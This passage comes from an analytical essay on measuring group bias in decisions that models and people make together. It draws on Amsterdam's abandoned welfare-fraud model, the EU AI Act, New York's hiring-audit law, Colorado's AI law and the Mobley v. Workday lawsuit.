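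According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision on the benefit. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. The published results show who was wrongly flagged but not who lost benefits, so they measure the gap between groups in the model's advice but not in the final decisions. The correction had already failed in the model's advice, before employees could widen or narrow the gap by overriding it. A bank that runs the three-condition test should therefore measure the gap in its model's advice again on live cases instead of relying on the figures from development.

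Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that a model with "enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. That choice makes sense if a model must be free of bias before a city may use it, but is harder to defend if the model should be judged against caseworkers working alone. The pilot produced no agreed comparison between the two.

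### What the rules measure

Few rules on automated decisions require anyone to compare final decisions by group. The table shows what four well-known ones examine.

| | Model | Person's role | Final decisions by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Data and performance | Ability to oversee and override | Not required |
| New York City's audit law | Selection rates by group | Not examined | Not required |
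| Colorado's amended law | Data used about an individual | Human review | Not among its main duties |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | In dispute | In dispute | Central to the claims |

The EU AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires their makers to examine the training data for possible biases. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it. A bank could comply with both articles and still not know whether its officers' overrides widen a gap between groups.

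These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment did not change what the duties on data and human oversight require.

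New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Employers who use an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate how often it selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 45%/60% = 0.75. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. The audit covers only the tool's output, so recruiters could hire only men from a balanced shortlist without affecting the result. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

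Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, as narrower. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in a decision, show refused customers the data it used and let them correct mistakes. Draft regulations from October also cover "meaningful human review". These duties may help a customer whose file contains an error. They would not reveal that officers overrule good advice more often for one group, because no single customer can see that pattern. It is also unclear how soon the state will enforce the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold because of a suit by the AI company xAI.

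California comes closer to measuring joint decisions, at least in bail cases. A statute quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) requires the state's Judicial Council to publish defendants' risk levels each year by race, gender and whether the court released or detained them. Outsiders could use these figures to begin to separate gaps between groups in the risk scores from those in the courts' release decisions.

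In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Workday asked the court in November to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

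In its defence, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings. The company adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence because people join such a case after employers turn them down, so their outcomes would look alike whether or not the software lowered anyone's chances. A proper comparison would need data on everyone who applied, including those who got the job.

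An employer could make the opposite argument and blame the software, and then nobody would be responsible for the combined result. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred the employer's argument since October 2026, so employers there can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Objections to wider testing

Testing costs money. The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, even though the Act doesn't require a randomised trial (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, already considers the Act's demands on such systems excessive. In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no estimate of what its rules would cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the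 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

Randomising cases adds little to the expense of a trial. Dane County did it with case numbers and a printer. Collecting outcomes costs more, and waiting for them took up to two years in that trial. Building a model and then abandoning it is also expensive. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, which it abandoned, plus €35,000 for consultants.

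One might also object to using a model that the bank believes is biased to advise officers on real applications. The bank could instead have officers decide closed cases again, which would affect no one. Amsterdam's investigators did something similar before the pilot, when they rechecked old applications. But officers may take less care when nothing depends on their answers.

Most employers will never have enough applicants from a small minority to measure a gap of a few points, let alone a gap for women within that minority. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women unfairly treated in ways that would be hard to detect. Employers that use the same software could pool their results, and Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Pooling would help show what a tool does on average,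 but it could hide one employer whose recruiters undo the correction, just as Virginia's statewide average hid differences between judges.

Testing fairness by group also requires sensitive records about each person. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse individual files, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. This protected applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An independent auditor with access to the files would be better where the law allows it.

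Finally, the necessary data may be split between a software company, which holds the scores, and employers, which hold the hiring decisions. Workday says that its customers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case contained no ages. Under those conditions, nobody can work out how much of the final gap between groups comes from the scores and how much from the employers' decisions. To test joint decisions, regulators would have to require a record of each recommendation, linked to the final decision and the applicant's group.
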